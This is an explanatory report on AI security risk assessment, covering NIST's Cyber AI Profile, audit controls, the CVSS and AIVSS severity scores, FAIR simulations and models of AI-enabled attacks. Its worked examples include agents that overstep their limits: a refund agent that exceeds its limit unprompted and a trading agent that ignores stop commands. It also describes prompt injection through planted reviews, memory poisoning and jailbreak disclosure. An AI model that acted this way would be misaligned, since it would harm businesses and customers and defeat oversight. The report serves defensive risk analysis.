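NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework starts from outcomes instead of threats. It lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories. Each subcategory states an outcome, such as managing the credentials of everyone who can log in, and the organisation chooses the controls to achieve it.

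Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through this list and add notes on AI. Their preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, came out in December 2025. It assumes that the organisation already has a security programme, and leaves anything beyond cybersecurity out of scope. The notes fall under three focus areas:

- *Secure* covers the protection of AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
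- *Defend* covers the use of AI in an organisation's own security work, such as sorting thousands of alerts, and the risks of doing so.
- *Thwart* covers preparation for attackers who use AI.

The draft also gives each subcategory a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. Priority 1 is "high", for outcomes that organisations should typically deal with immediately, and priority 2 is "moderate", for those that come next. Priority 3 is "foundational", for outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent.

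The outcome for subcategory PR.AA-01, for example, is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. The advice for AI in general is to give each AI system a unique identity so that staff can trace what it does. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for a public meeting in April, contains the following notes, which NIST labels as samples.

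| Focus area | Priority | Notes in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need their own credentials, and organisations need to trace actions to the system that took them |
| Defend | 2 | AI can spot unusual logins that older rules miss, and defensive AI agents need traceable identities too |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, because AI makes it easier for attackers to gain access to credentials |

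The retailer's chatbot might share a database account with the website. If a customer's address leaked, the log would show that the shared account had read the record, but not whether the chatbot or the website was using it. With separate accounts, investigators could tell which one had read the record within minutes, and the retailer could shut off the chatbot without taking down the website. A separate account would also let the retailer apply least privilege by limiting the chatbot to the permissions it needs, which isn't possible while the website depends on the same account.

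Traceability has limits, though. The log would show that the chatbot read a stranger's record, but not whether it was following an injected instruction or had misunderstood the customer. To find out, the retailer would need to keep the conversation and the text the chatbot had read, which may also contain personal data.

PR.AA-01 lists 14 SP 800-53 controls and an ATLAS mitigation among its references. Someone building a risk engine could use these references as a reading list, but they don't show which control would achieve PR.AA-01's outcome in a particular system, or how well.

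### What reviewers asked NIST to change

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments. Participants supported the project, according to NIST, but wanted more examples of AI agents, more use cases and guidance on testing. They also wanted a version that software can read, which would make the Profile much easier to load into a risk engine. Their request for detailed help with implementation conflicts with their request for guidelines general enough to last as the technology changes. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) also lists AI attack surfaces and the need for consistent terms among the main themes.

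The priorities caused the most confusion. Reviewers asked how NIST had chosen them, and what it meant for one subcategory to have different priorities in different focus areas. The word "foundational" didn't help, since NIST had to explain that it did not mean low priority. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the April meeting, the agency considers four options:

1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
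2. Add a fourth level for work that has to come before everything else.
3. Replace priorities with a rating of how far AI changes ordinary practice.
4. Remove the priorities.

NIST prefers the last option. It argues that hospitals, shops and power companies have different priorities, that today's urgent AI work may soon be routine, and that an organisation using two profiles could find that they conflict. A low priority in an official document could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs.

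The sample for the third option shows how difficult such ratings are. It rates PR.AA-01 "substantial" under Thwart, although the note beside it begins by saying that standard practices apply. The rating may be only a placeholder, but readers cannot tell from it whether AI changes anything.

Removing the priorities is probably right for anyone with a risk engine, because the engine calculates priorities for each system and a ranking meant for every industry could only interfere with them. A small company without an engine loses more, because it would have a long list of outcomes and no suggested place to start.

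Reviewers also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST uses where it found nothing specific to AI. Organisations disagree about what counts as standard, and some reviewers thought the phrase hid real differences, such as prompt attacks and the theft of models through their outputs. The phrase is sometimes reasonable, though. As NIST points out, encrypting a model's parameters is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

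NIST proposes to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified" instead. This is clearer, but NIST's preferred definition adds that the existing programme is sufficient for AI systems. Reviewers could have missed an AI-specific problem, especially with agents, which organisations have used for only a short time. NIST also considered a more careful definition, which included a reminder to apply safeguards to an AI system's outputs and actions so that people could still verify the results. That reminder would be worth keeping for an agent that can issue refunds.

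The April meeting was the first of three, and the other two covered AI agents and formats for the Profile. The project has since become the Cyber SI Profile, after the government changed its terminology. The draft keeps its old name, and NIST lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". Organisations can use the December 2025 text now, but its priorities and some of its wording are likely to change.

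### Overlays and other standards

The Profile describes outcomes, so NIST is also writing guidance on controls. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) describes five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For each, NIST chooses an example system, assesses its risks, adapts the controls and looks for gaps. These use cases are more specific than SAFE-AI's four elements, which is useful because an agent that can spend money needs different safeguards from a model that predicts demand.

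Work on the overlays has been slow. NIST planned to issue a public draft of the first one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. When the agency renamed the project in October 2026, the latest text on its page was still a January outline for predictive models, circulated for discussion (NIST, 2026). The April slides show five volumes planned for 2026 and early 2027: a general volume and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, secure development and agents. The agents volume is listed last, although the retailer probably needs guidance for its agent more urgently than for its fraud model.

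NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for other software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, sees new challenges in AI but doesn't think they necessarily require fundamental changes in how organisations handle security. This view is persuasive for stolen passwords, unpatched servers and excessive permissions, but less so for prompt injection, because the usual control, separating data from commands, isn't fully available.

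Two standards from outside the American system cover similar topics. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 27005, so it suits organisations that already manage security under ISO/IEC 27001. The baseline from ETSI, a European standards body, sets security requirements for AI from design to disposal. Disposal is easy to forget, and the retailer may delete its old complaints but leave behind a retired model that was trained on them.

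### What an audit can show

The main advantage of building on SP 800-53 is that organisations already know how to use it. SAFE-AI lists 100 controls that AI may affect, and 85 of them belong to at least one of NIST's standard baselines, the minimum sets of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An agency will therefore already have many of them in place, along with staff who know how to check them. The other 15 include recording where components came from and "tainting", which means marking a model so its owner can recognise a stolen copy.

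An audit also produces evidence that a risk engine lacks. When an analyst marks a control as present in Spyderisk, the engine accepts the entry without verifying it. An assessor can check the chatbot's permissions, read its logs and interview the person responsible. If the permissions are too broad, the finding goes into a plan with a date for fixing them. The retailer could combine the two methods by marking a control as present in the engine only after an assessor has confirmed it.

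The disadvantage is that an assessor can confirm every control without learning how the model behaves. Suppose the retailer's filter stops nine out of ten injected reviews. If a fraudster posts 20 different reviews, and each independently has a one in ten chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent. With a filter that stops 999 in 1,000, it would be about 2 per cent. An assessor could record either filter simply as input validation.

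SAFE-AI tells assessors to ask how often the organisation carries out penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and how it evaluates the model against adversarial attacks. The expected answers give a frequency, scope or method, but not the test results. Kressel and colleagues don't report any trial of their controls on a working AI system, or give figures for how much each control reduces the success of an attack. The Cyber AI Profile also rests on judgement, since Megas and colleagues drew on published literature, expert advice and public meetings.

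Kressel and colleagues exclude fairness, equity, explainability and reliability from their method because they don't consider them directly related to security. However, one of the 40 threats is "AI bias", which they say can come from unrepresentative data as well as from an attack. The controls for it are mostly general, such as security plans, rules of behaviour and baseline configurations. An assessor could confirm that all of these are in place without measuring how often the fraud model refuses honest customers from different groups.

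SAFE-AI gives even less attention to false answers. It reprints a NIST list of 12 AI risks that includes confidently stated falsehoods, but none of SAFE-AI's own 40 threats covers them. The retailer's chatbot could therefore pass the whole assessment and still misstate the returns policy.

The retailer can fill part of this gap within the existing process by asking for results as well as methods. For the filter, the results would be the number of injected reviews in a test and the number that the chatbot followed. For the returns policy, they would be the share of wrong answers to a fixed set of customer questions. The retailer would have to repeat both tests whenever the cloud company updated the model, because an update can change the chatbot's behaviour even when no control in the security plan changes.

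## Scoring the severity of weaknesses in AI agents

An audit may find fifty weaknesses in the retailer's systems, too many for the security team to fix in a week. Teams usually give each weakness a severity score to decide which to fix first. The usual choice for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which OWASP has extended to AI agents.

### Why CVSS suits a fixed software flaw

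CVSS rates a flaw from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. The bug-bounty company Intigriti explains that FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, owns the scheme and that the latest version is 4.0. An assessor answers set questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether the attack needs a login. Other questions cover how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the flawed system and any connected systems would lose.

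Software then converts the answers into a six-digit code and looks it up in a table of 270 scores. It lowers the score if the answers are milder than the worst case for that code, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

Suppose the search box on the retailer's website has a SQL injection flaw, which means the database will run commands that a visitor types into the box. One severity score can apply to every shop with the same version of the software, because they all have the same flaw, any engineer can reproduce it, and a patch removes it.

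The same prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the damage depends on the agent's tools. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* notes that CVSS considers only static characteristics, so it doesn't measure how easily instructions can hijack an agent. *SkillVetBench* (2026) gives CVSS scores for malicious "skills", which are add-on packages for agents. The skills that exposed data averaged 1.84, in the low band, although an AI judge found them suspicious.

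### How AIVSS adds agency to the score

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP argues that SQL injection is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent, which could read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

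The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the two ends of each scale and invented ratings for the retailer's refund agent.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 (issues refunds alone) |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 1 (database, payments, email) |
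| Language | Structured inputs only | Prompts directly drive planning and tool use | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 (orders, emails, stock levels) |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Full record of every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 (partial logs) |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 (remembers past complaints) |
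| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0.5 (one account per tool) |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Complex coordination | 0.5 (works with a stock agent) |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or run code it has written | 0.5 (can edit its own prompt) |

The ratings add up to 8. Two formulas turn this sum into a score:

*AARS* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

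*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *AARS*) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount that agency adds to the CVSS score. It fills part of the gap between that score and 10, so the total can't exceed 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents are often written in plain language and need little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

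If the SQL injection flaw has a CVSS score of 8.0, agency adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.55. Without mitigation, the score is 9.6, so the flaw moves from high to critical.

This formula improves on version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol for agents, still used version 0.5 in August. In one case, a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 5 gave 6.7, so accounting for the agent's abilities made the flaw look less severe. Version 0.8 gives 9.4 for the same inputs. Anyone who quotes an AIVSS score therefore needs to state the version.

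### OWASP's ten core risks

AIVSS comes with a list of ten core risks for agents, and OWASP works through one example of each. In all ten examples, OWASP assumes a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective mitigation.

| Core risk | OWASP's example, in brief | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9 | 9.9 |
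| Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator rights from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | One crafted message pushes other agents into errors | 7.1 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | A criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
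| Memory and context manipulation | An employee poisons the database that a publicity agent relies on | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Insecure critical systems interaction | False data lead an agent to shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | A compromised software library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | A defect leaves gaps in the logs of several agents | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
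| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The water example shows why an extension is useful, since few people would call the loss of a city's water supply a medium-severity problem. But AIVSS would give a team little help in deciding which of these ten findings to fix first. Seven of the AIVSS scores are critical and the other three are high, while the CVSS scores cover all four bands from low to critical. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places in the ranking, and both end up critical, although OWASP says its method can significantly reshuffle the order of findings.

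When agency adds more to the score than the flaw itself, OWASP also recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on a patch. The last row is an example, with a CVSS score of 2.1 and an uplift of 5.0. OWASP's advice is sound, and a team can follow it without trusting the exact score.

### A protected flaw and an agent with no flaw

In all of OWASP's examples, CVSS can score the weakness and the agent lacks effective protection. The two tests below, which are not OWASP's, apply its formula to the retailer's agent, one with a weakness that CVSS cannot score and the other with effective protection in place. Both keep the factor sum at 8 and the threat multiplier at 0.97.

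| Case | No mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, CVSS 8.0 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| No software flaw, CVSS entered as 0 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

In the first test, strong mitigation reduces the score to 6.4, below the CVSS score of 8.0, which OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor". One could read the floor as applying only before mitigation, and good controls should lower the score. However, OWASP says the mitigation multiplier stops at 0.67 because no mitigation can remove all the risk that agency adds, yet the formula also takes a third off the original flaw. If the multiplier applied only to the uplift, the score would be 9.0.

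The mitigation rating also affects the score more than anything else. With strong mitigation, no weakness can score above 6.7, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 is rated medium. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, raising all ten factors from 0 to 1 adds less than two points, while going from no mitigation to strong mitigation removes more than three in the retailer's case. If the retailer requires approval for every refund and halves the rating for tools, the factor sum falls to 6.5, but the score falls only from 9.6 to 9.3. A manager could lower the score more by arguing that the existing mitigations are strong. OWASP does require evidence that strong mitigations work under real conditions, so the score depends heavily on how strictly the assessor checks that evidence.

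The second test uses the earlier example of an agent that exceeds its refund limit to clear a backlog. The software has no flaw, so there is no CVSS score to start from. Entering 0 gives a score of 7.8, which is high, but an agent with the same ten ratings that had never broken a rule would also get 7.8. The score reflects only how much agency the system has, so it would be the same however much the agent overpaid.

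The threat multiplier doesn't fit this case either, because it rates the maturity of an attack and there was no attack. If the assessor chose "theoretical", the score would drop to 4.0.

An assessor might still find a flaw, because the refund limit appeared only in the agent's instructions and the payment software didn't enforce it. CVSS could probably score that missing check, and adding the check would help. But the score would reflect how the retailer could have stopped the agent, not why the agent exceeded its limit or how often it might do so again.

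OWASP takes a similar view of "Rogue Agents", an entry in its separate Top 10 for agents. It treats them as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement rather than as a vulnerability in their own right. Its description of tool misuse does include a trading agent that, without an attacker, misreads a prompt, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to stop, but that agent is not among the ten scored examples.

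### CORTEX starts from recorded failures

A scheme that doesn't require a software flaw could handle the refund agent better. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,200 real incidents and sorts AI failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, from faulty inputs to harms that appear after deployment. One aim is to let an organisation compare different kinds of problems, such as a chatbot that invents facts and a recommendation system that gets worse as its data change.

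CORTEX combines likelihood and impact into a score, giving extra weight to severe outcomes. It then adjusts the score for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of deployment and the risk that remains after controls. The governance adjustment draws on rules and guidelines such as the EU's AI Act. Finally, CORTEX uses simulation to estimate how much the score could vary, because a model's behaviour can change after retraining or when its inputs change.

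| | AIVSS | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A flaw with a CVSS score | A type of failure found in past incidents |
| Likelihood | Only the maturity of the attack | An estimate for each vulnerability |
| Effect of regulation | None | A governance adjustment |
| Uncertainty | One number | A simulated range |

CORTEX suits the refund agent better because its score depends on how often the agent will exceed its limit and how much harm that will do. The retailer still has to estimate both, because incident counts alone don't give likelihoods.

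Adding governance to the same score can help a compliance officer, who may want a higher score for a system that the law regulates strictly. But an engineer needs to know whether the agent is dangerous or merely subject to more rules. Separate scores for severity and governance would serve both of them better.

### Arithmetic on ordinal scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank weaknesses by severity without measuring how much more severe one is than another. A step from 5.0 to 6.0 may represent a much smaller increase in harm than one from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores and to treat all scores within a band as equivalent.

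Suppose one agent has weaknesses scored 9.9 and 4.1, and another has two scored 7.1. Their averages are 7.0 and 7.1, so the second agent looks slightly worse, even though the first has a critical weakness that could do more damage than the other three combined. The average CVSS scores in *SkillVetBench* can hide critical weaknesses in the same way, so they are rough indications at best.

The warning is correct, but it also applies to OWASP's own formula. Subtracting a CVSS score from 10, adding half-points and multiplying by 0.67 make sense only if the steps on the scale are equal. CORTEX has the same problem wherever its likelihood and impact are ordered levels instead of measured quantities. Spyderisk avoids multiplication by looking up each pair of levels in a table.

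The problem remains with severity bands, because a small disagreement can move a score across a boundary. OWASP rates the assistant in its goal-manipulation example at 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. Under OWASP's rubric, however, a 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. Agents that can only change their own prompts or settings get 0.5. A rating of 0.5 would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the finding's severity from high to medium.

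OWASP calls the mitigation value of 0.67 a provisional figure that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

### Whether ten equal weights are justified

AIVSS gives each factor a tenth of the total weight, so long-term memory counts as much as the power to act without approval, though few security teams would agree with that weighting. Adding the factors also ignores how they interact. Autonomy is nearly harmless in an agent with no tools, and powerful tools are less worrying if a person approves every use, but each factor adds the same amount to the score regardless of the others.

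Some factors also do little to distinguish between agents. OWASP rates opacity at 1 in all ten of its examples and gives autonomy the same rating in nine of them. Scores for the language, opacity and non-determinism factors will be high for many agents built on language models, which helps explain why the overall scores cluster at the high end.

OWASP's formula weights every factor equally, but its December 2025 survey of contributors suggests that the weights should differ. OWASP concludes from the survey that autonomy, authorisation and connections to real-world systems are the main drivers of perceived severity, and says the results support a "weighted" approach. The contributors also ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, while OWASP's example of it gets the lowest score of the ten. The example describes a mild case, so its score does not quite contradict the ranking,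 but it shows that one example reveals little about a whole category.

Equal weights are still defensible for a first version because nobody has enough data on agent failures to calculate better ones, and invented weights would make the score look more precise than it is. A reasonable next step would be to keep the ten ratings but require a separate warning whenever autonomy and tools are both rated 1.

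### How far assessors agree

A shared scoring system is useful only if different assessors reach similar scores. OWASP reports no test of whether two assessors would give an agent the same ten ratings. Analysts often give the same vulnerability different CVSS scores, according to researchers quoted by Schneier (2023) in *Inconsistencies in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*. When the researchers later asked 59 participants to rate the same vulnerabilities again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings. Training may not be enough to fix this. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found that individual characteristics mattered more than professional experience or formal education.

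In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other schemes. Three language models assigned the scores, and the researchers checked the reasoning and averaged the results. They concluded that the scores varied too little to distinguish the attacks well. For example, eight attacks that alter a text to fool a model received only two CVSS scores, 5.9 and 7.5. But the eight prompt injection attacks ranged from 5.9 to 9.3, so CVSS did distinguish some of them.

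The study is more useful for the scoring disagreements it reports. CVSS scores depend partly on whether an attack needs another user to do something. One model said it did because the attacker had to type to the chatbot, and the researchers had to explain the criterion. When another model gave two attacks identical scores under a different scheme, they asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed several ratings. These interventions make the results a poor guide to how much scores naturally vary, and averaging the scores also hides how far the three models disagreed. The study also can't show how consistently human experts would score these attacks.

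*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports much closer agreement on a simpler task. Its seven-level scale rates the worst action an agent actually took by whether anyone can reverse it, whether it affected other people or shared systems, and whether it gave someone new access. The top level is for a series of increasingly harmful actions. Three AI judges rated 188 test runs and reached an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This close agreement didn't guarantee accuracy, since all three judges rated every top-level case two levels too low.

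The scale also recorded a failure that a count of successful attacks did not include. In one test, a filter that removed dangerous tools appeared to cut successful attacks from 40 per cent to zero, but in one run the agent still contacted the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event.

The retailer could use such a scale for its refund agent, since it rates the agent's actions and doesn't require a software flaw. But the retailer would first have to change the rule in Owiredu-Ashley's scoring program that counts an action only if it serves an attacker's stated goal. Under that rule, an excessive refund that nobody prompted would get the lowest level. The scale also ignores amounts, so refunds of £5 and £50,000 to the same wrong person would get the same level.

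### The case for a rough common scale

Without a shared scale, the company that receives a report can decide for itself how serious the problem is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes AI developers who listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetable for repairs. CVSS has remained in use for two decades despite its inconsistencies, partly because even a rough score gives both sides a specific rating to argue about.

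AI developers now want something similar for jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework it had been developing with partner organisations. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the publication to 30 June 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this scale grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria suit jailbreaks, which by definition involve an attacker, but are hard to apply to an agent that overspends unprompted.

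The ratings behind an AIVSS score are more useful than the total. If the retailer scores a flaw 9.6 and an outside tester scores it 7.9, comparing their ratings may show that they disagree only about whether the mitigation is partial or absent, which they can settle with a test. OWASP's template for machine-readable reports requires the CVSS answers, the ten ratings and both multipliers, but its general instructions make them optional. The retailer should always include them, along with the version of AIVSS it used.

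## Estimating probabilities and losses

A severity score helps the retailer decide which flaw to fix first, but not whether a safeguard that costs £30,000 a year is worth buying. For that decision, the retailer needs an estimate of what the attacks are likely to cost.

### FAIR and Monte Carlo simulation

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the most mature method for expressing cyber risk in money, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts. An analyst estimates three factors:

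- *Threat event frequency* is how often a threat event, such as an attack, occurs in a year.
- *Vulnerability* is the chance that the event causes a loss. Elsewhere in security, the word means a weakness.
- *Loss magnitude* is the cost of each loss.

The analyst gives each of the three factors as a distribution, which is a range of values with some more likely than others. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each distribution and multiplies them together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results form a distribution of annual losses.

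Suppose fraudsters hide instructions in product reviews to make a retailer's AI agent pay them refunds. For each quantity below, the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the true value lies between the low and high figures.

| Input (invented) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious reviews a year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Chance that a review succeeds | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per success | £1,000 | £5,000 | £25,000 |

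The analyst uses a lognormal distribution, in which half the middle value and double the middle value are equally likely. Multiplying the three middle values gives £10,000 a year. Multiplying the lows gives £500 and the highs £200,000, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. The simulation accounts for this and gives a 90 per cent range of about £1,500 to £66,000.

Now suppose the retailer has never tested its filter, and the chance of success could be ten times lower or higher than 1 per cent.

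| Result | Success chance 0.5–2% | Success chance 0.1–10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median annual loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Mean annual loss | £19,000 | £46,000 |
| 90 per cent range | £1,500–£66,000 | £550–£180,000 |
| Chance of losing more than £100,000 | 2% | 10% |

The median stays the same, but the mean more than doubles because the wider range includes some very expensive outcomes. A £30,000 safeguard that stopped every attack would cost more than the mean loss in the first column but less than the mean loss in the second, so the decision to buy it depends on how uncertain the retailer is about one number.

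The retailer might do better to pay for a test before buying the safeguard. If it planted 1,000 malicious reviews and ten succeeded, it could return to roughly the narrower range, at least for the kinds of attack it had tried. If 100 succeeded, the chance of success would be about 10 per cent, and every loss figure in the first column would be ten times as large.

The example leaves out some of the variation between years, which a fuller simulation would capture by also drawing the number of successful attacks and a separate loss for each. The example also draws its three inputs independently. In practice, a fraud ring whose review worked would post more like it, so a high success rate would bring more attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that some FAIR-style models miss such connections.

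### A list of AI threats for the simulation

A simulation covers only the threats that somebody enters. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists AI threats for use in simulations and divides them into nine categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Use for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes | Prompt injection |
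| Poisoning | Malicious data or components that corrupt a model | Switched labels in training data |
| Privacy | Extraction or inference of sensitive information | Leaked personal data |
| Adversarial | Inputs designed to mislead a running model | An altered image that a model misreads |
| Biases | Discriminatory or unfair outputs | Discrimination through a stand-in for race or sex |
| Unreliable outputs | False or illogical outputs without outside manipulation | An invented source |
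| Drift | Loss of accuracy as real-world data change | A change in customers' behaviour |
| Supply chain | Attacks through other companies' components | A compromised pre-trained model |
| IP threat | Theft of models and other intellectual property | Copying a model through its outputs |

The categories contain 53 narrower threats. Huwyler links each category to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational. A privacy failure, for example, can lead to a fine. The shape of the distribution should also suit the threat. An analyst can count individual prompt injections, but the cost of drift builds up gradually as accuracy falls.

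The retailer could use the results to set aside a reserve that would cover its losses in 95 years out of 100. On the simplified refund figures, the reserve would be £66,000 with the narrower range for the success rate and £180,000 with the wider one.

Huwyler tested the list on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found a category for every one. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents, unreliable outputs for 36, supply chain for seven, and the other six categories together for nine.

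The result shows the list is broad. It includes failures without an attacker, which MITRE ATLAS leaves out. But "misuse" is so wide that few incidents could fall outside all nine categories, and Huwyler doesn't report checking whether a second person would sort the incidents the same way. Some categories also overlap. A tainted open-source model could count as poisoning or a supply-chain attack, and an analyst who entered it under both would count the loss twice.

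The test can't supply the numbers that a simulation needs. Its incident counts, like OWASP's, aren't frequencies, and Huwyler didn't use them to estimate losses. Companies rarely publish internal failures, which Huwyler thinks explains the low counts for biases and drift. The paper's account of the test is also inconsistent. One passage dates the incidents to 2019–2025 and ranks unreliable outputs and biases as the most common, while another dates them to May–November 2025 and ranks misuse first.

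### Attackers who use AI

Monte Carlo simulation can also estimate how much more harm attackers do with AI. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published models of nine kinds of cyber attack. They cover phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, floods of junk traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by a state. For each one, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors:

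*annual harm* = *attackers* × *attacks per attacker* × *chance of success* × *harm per success*

The first step is to estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies, copy their data and encrypt their files for ransom. The baseline is 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per successful attack. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about $102 million a year.

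The 6.4 per cent comes from splitting the attack into steps. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK and keep those whose failure would end the attack, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. They estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, then multiply the results. For example, they give the attackers a 65 per cent chance of moving to other machines. Multiplying avoids Spyderisk's tendency to overrate long attacks. However, each step can only succeed or fail, so a half-successful theft doesn't count.

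The harm figure adds $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. Published figures for the average ransom payment ranged from $550,000 to $2.73 million, partly because they covered companies of different sizes. To check their baseline, Murray and colleagues calculated the criminal earnings it implied, about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which they considered plausible.

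### From a benchmark score to a rise in risk

Nobody has measured how much each AI model improves each step of an attack, so Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indirect evidence. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking.

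Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for a scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, a low and high value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their differences and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

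For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers, and a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates for each scenario.

With AI at the level of late 2025, the computed risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most in the amateur phishing scenario. The risk was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios, the risk rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, while in others it rose because AI made attacks more likely to succeed or more harmful.

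The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean for the same reason that a wider range raised it in the refund example. The method may account for part of the apparent reduction.

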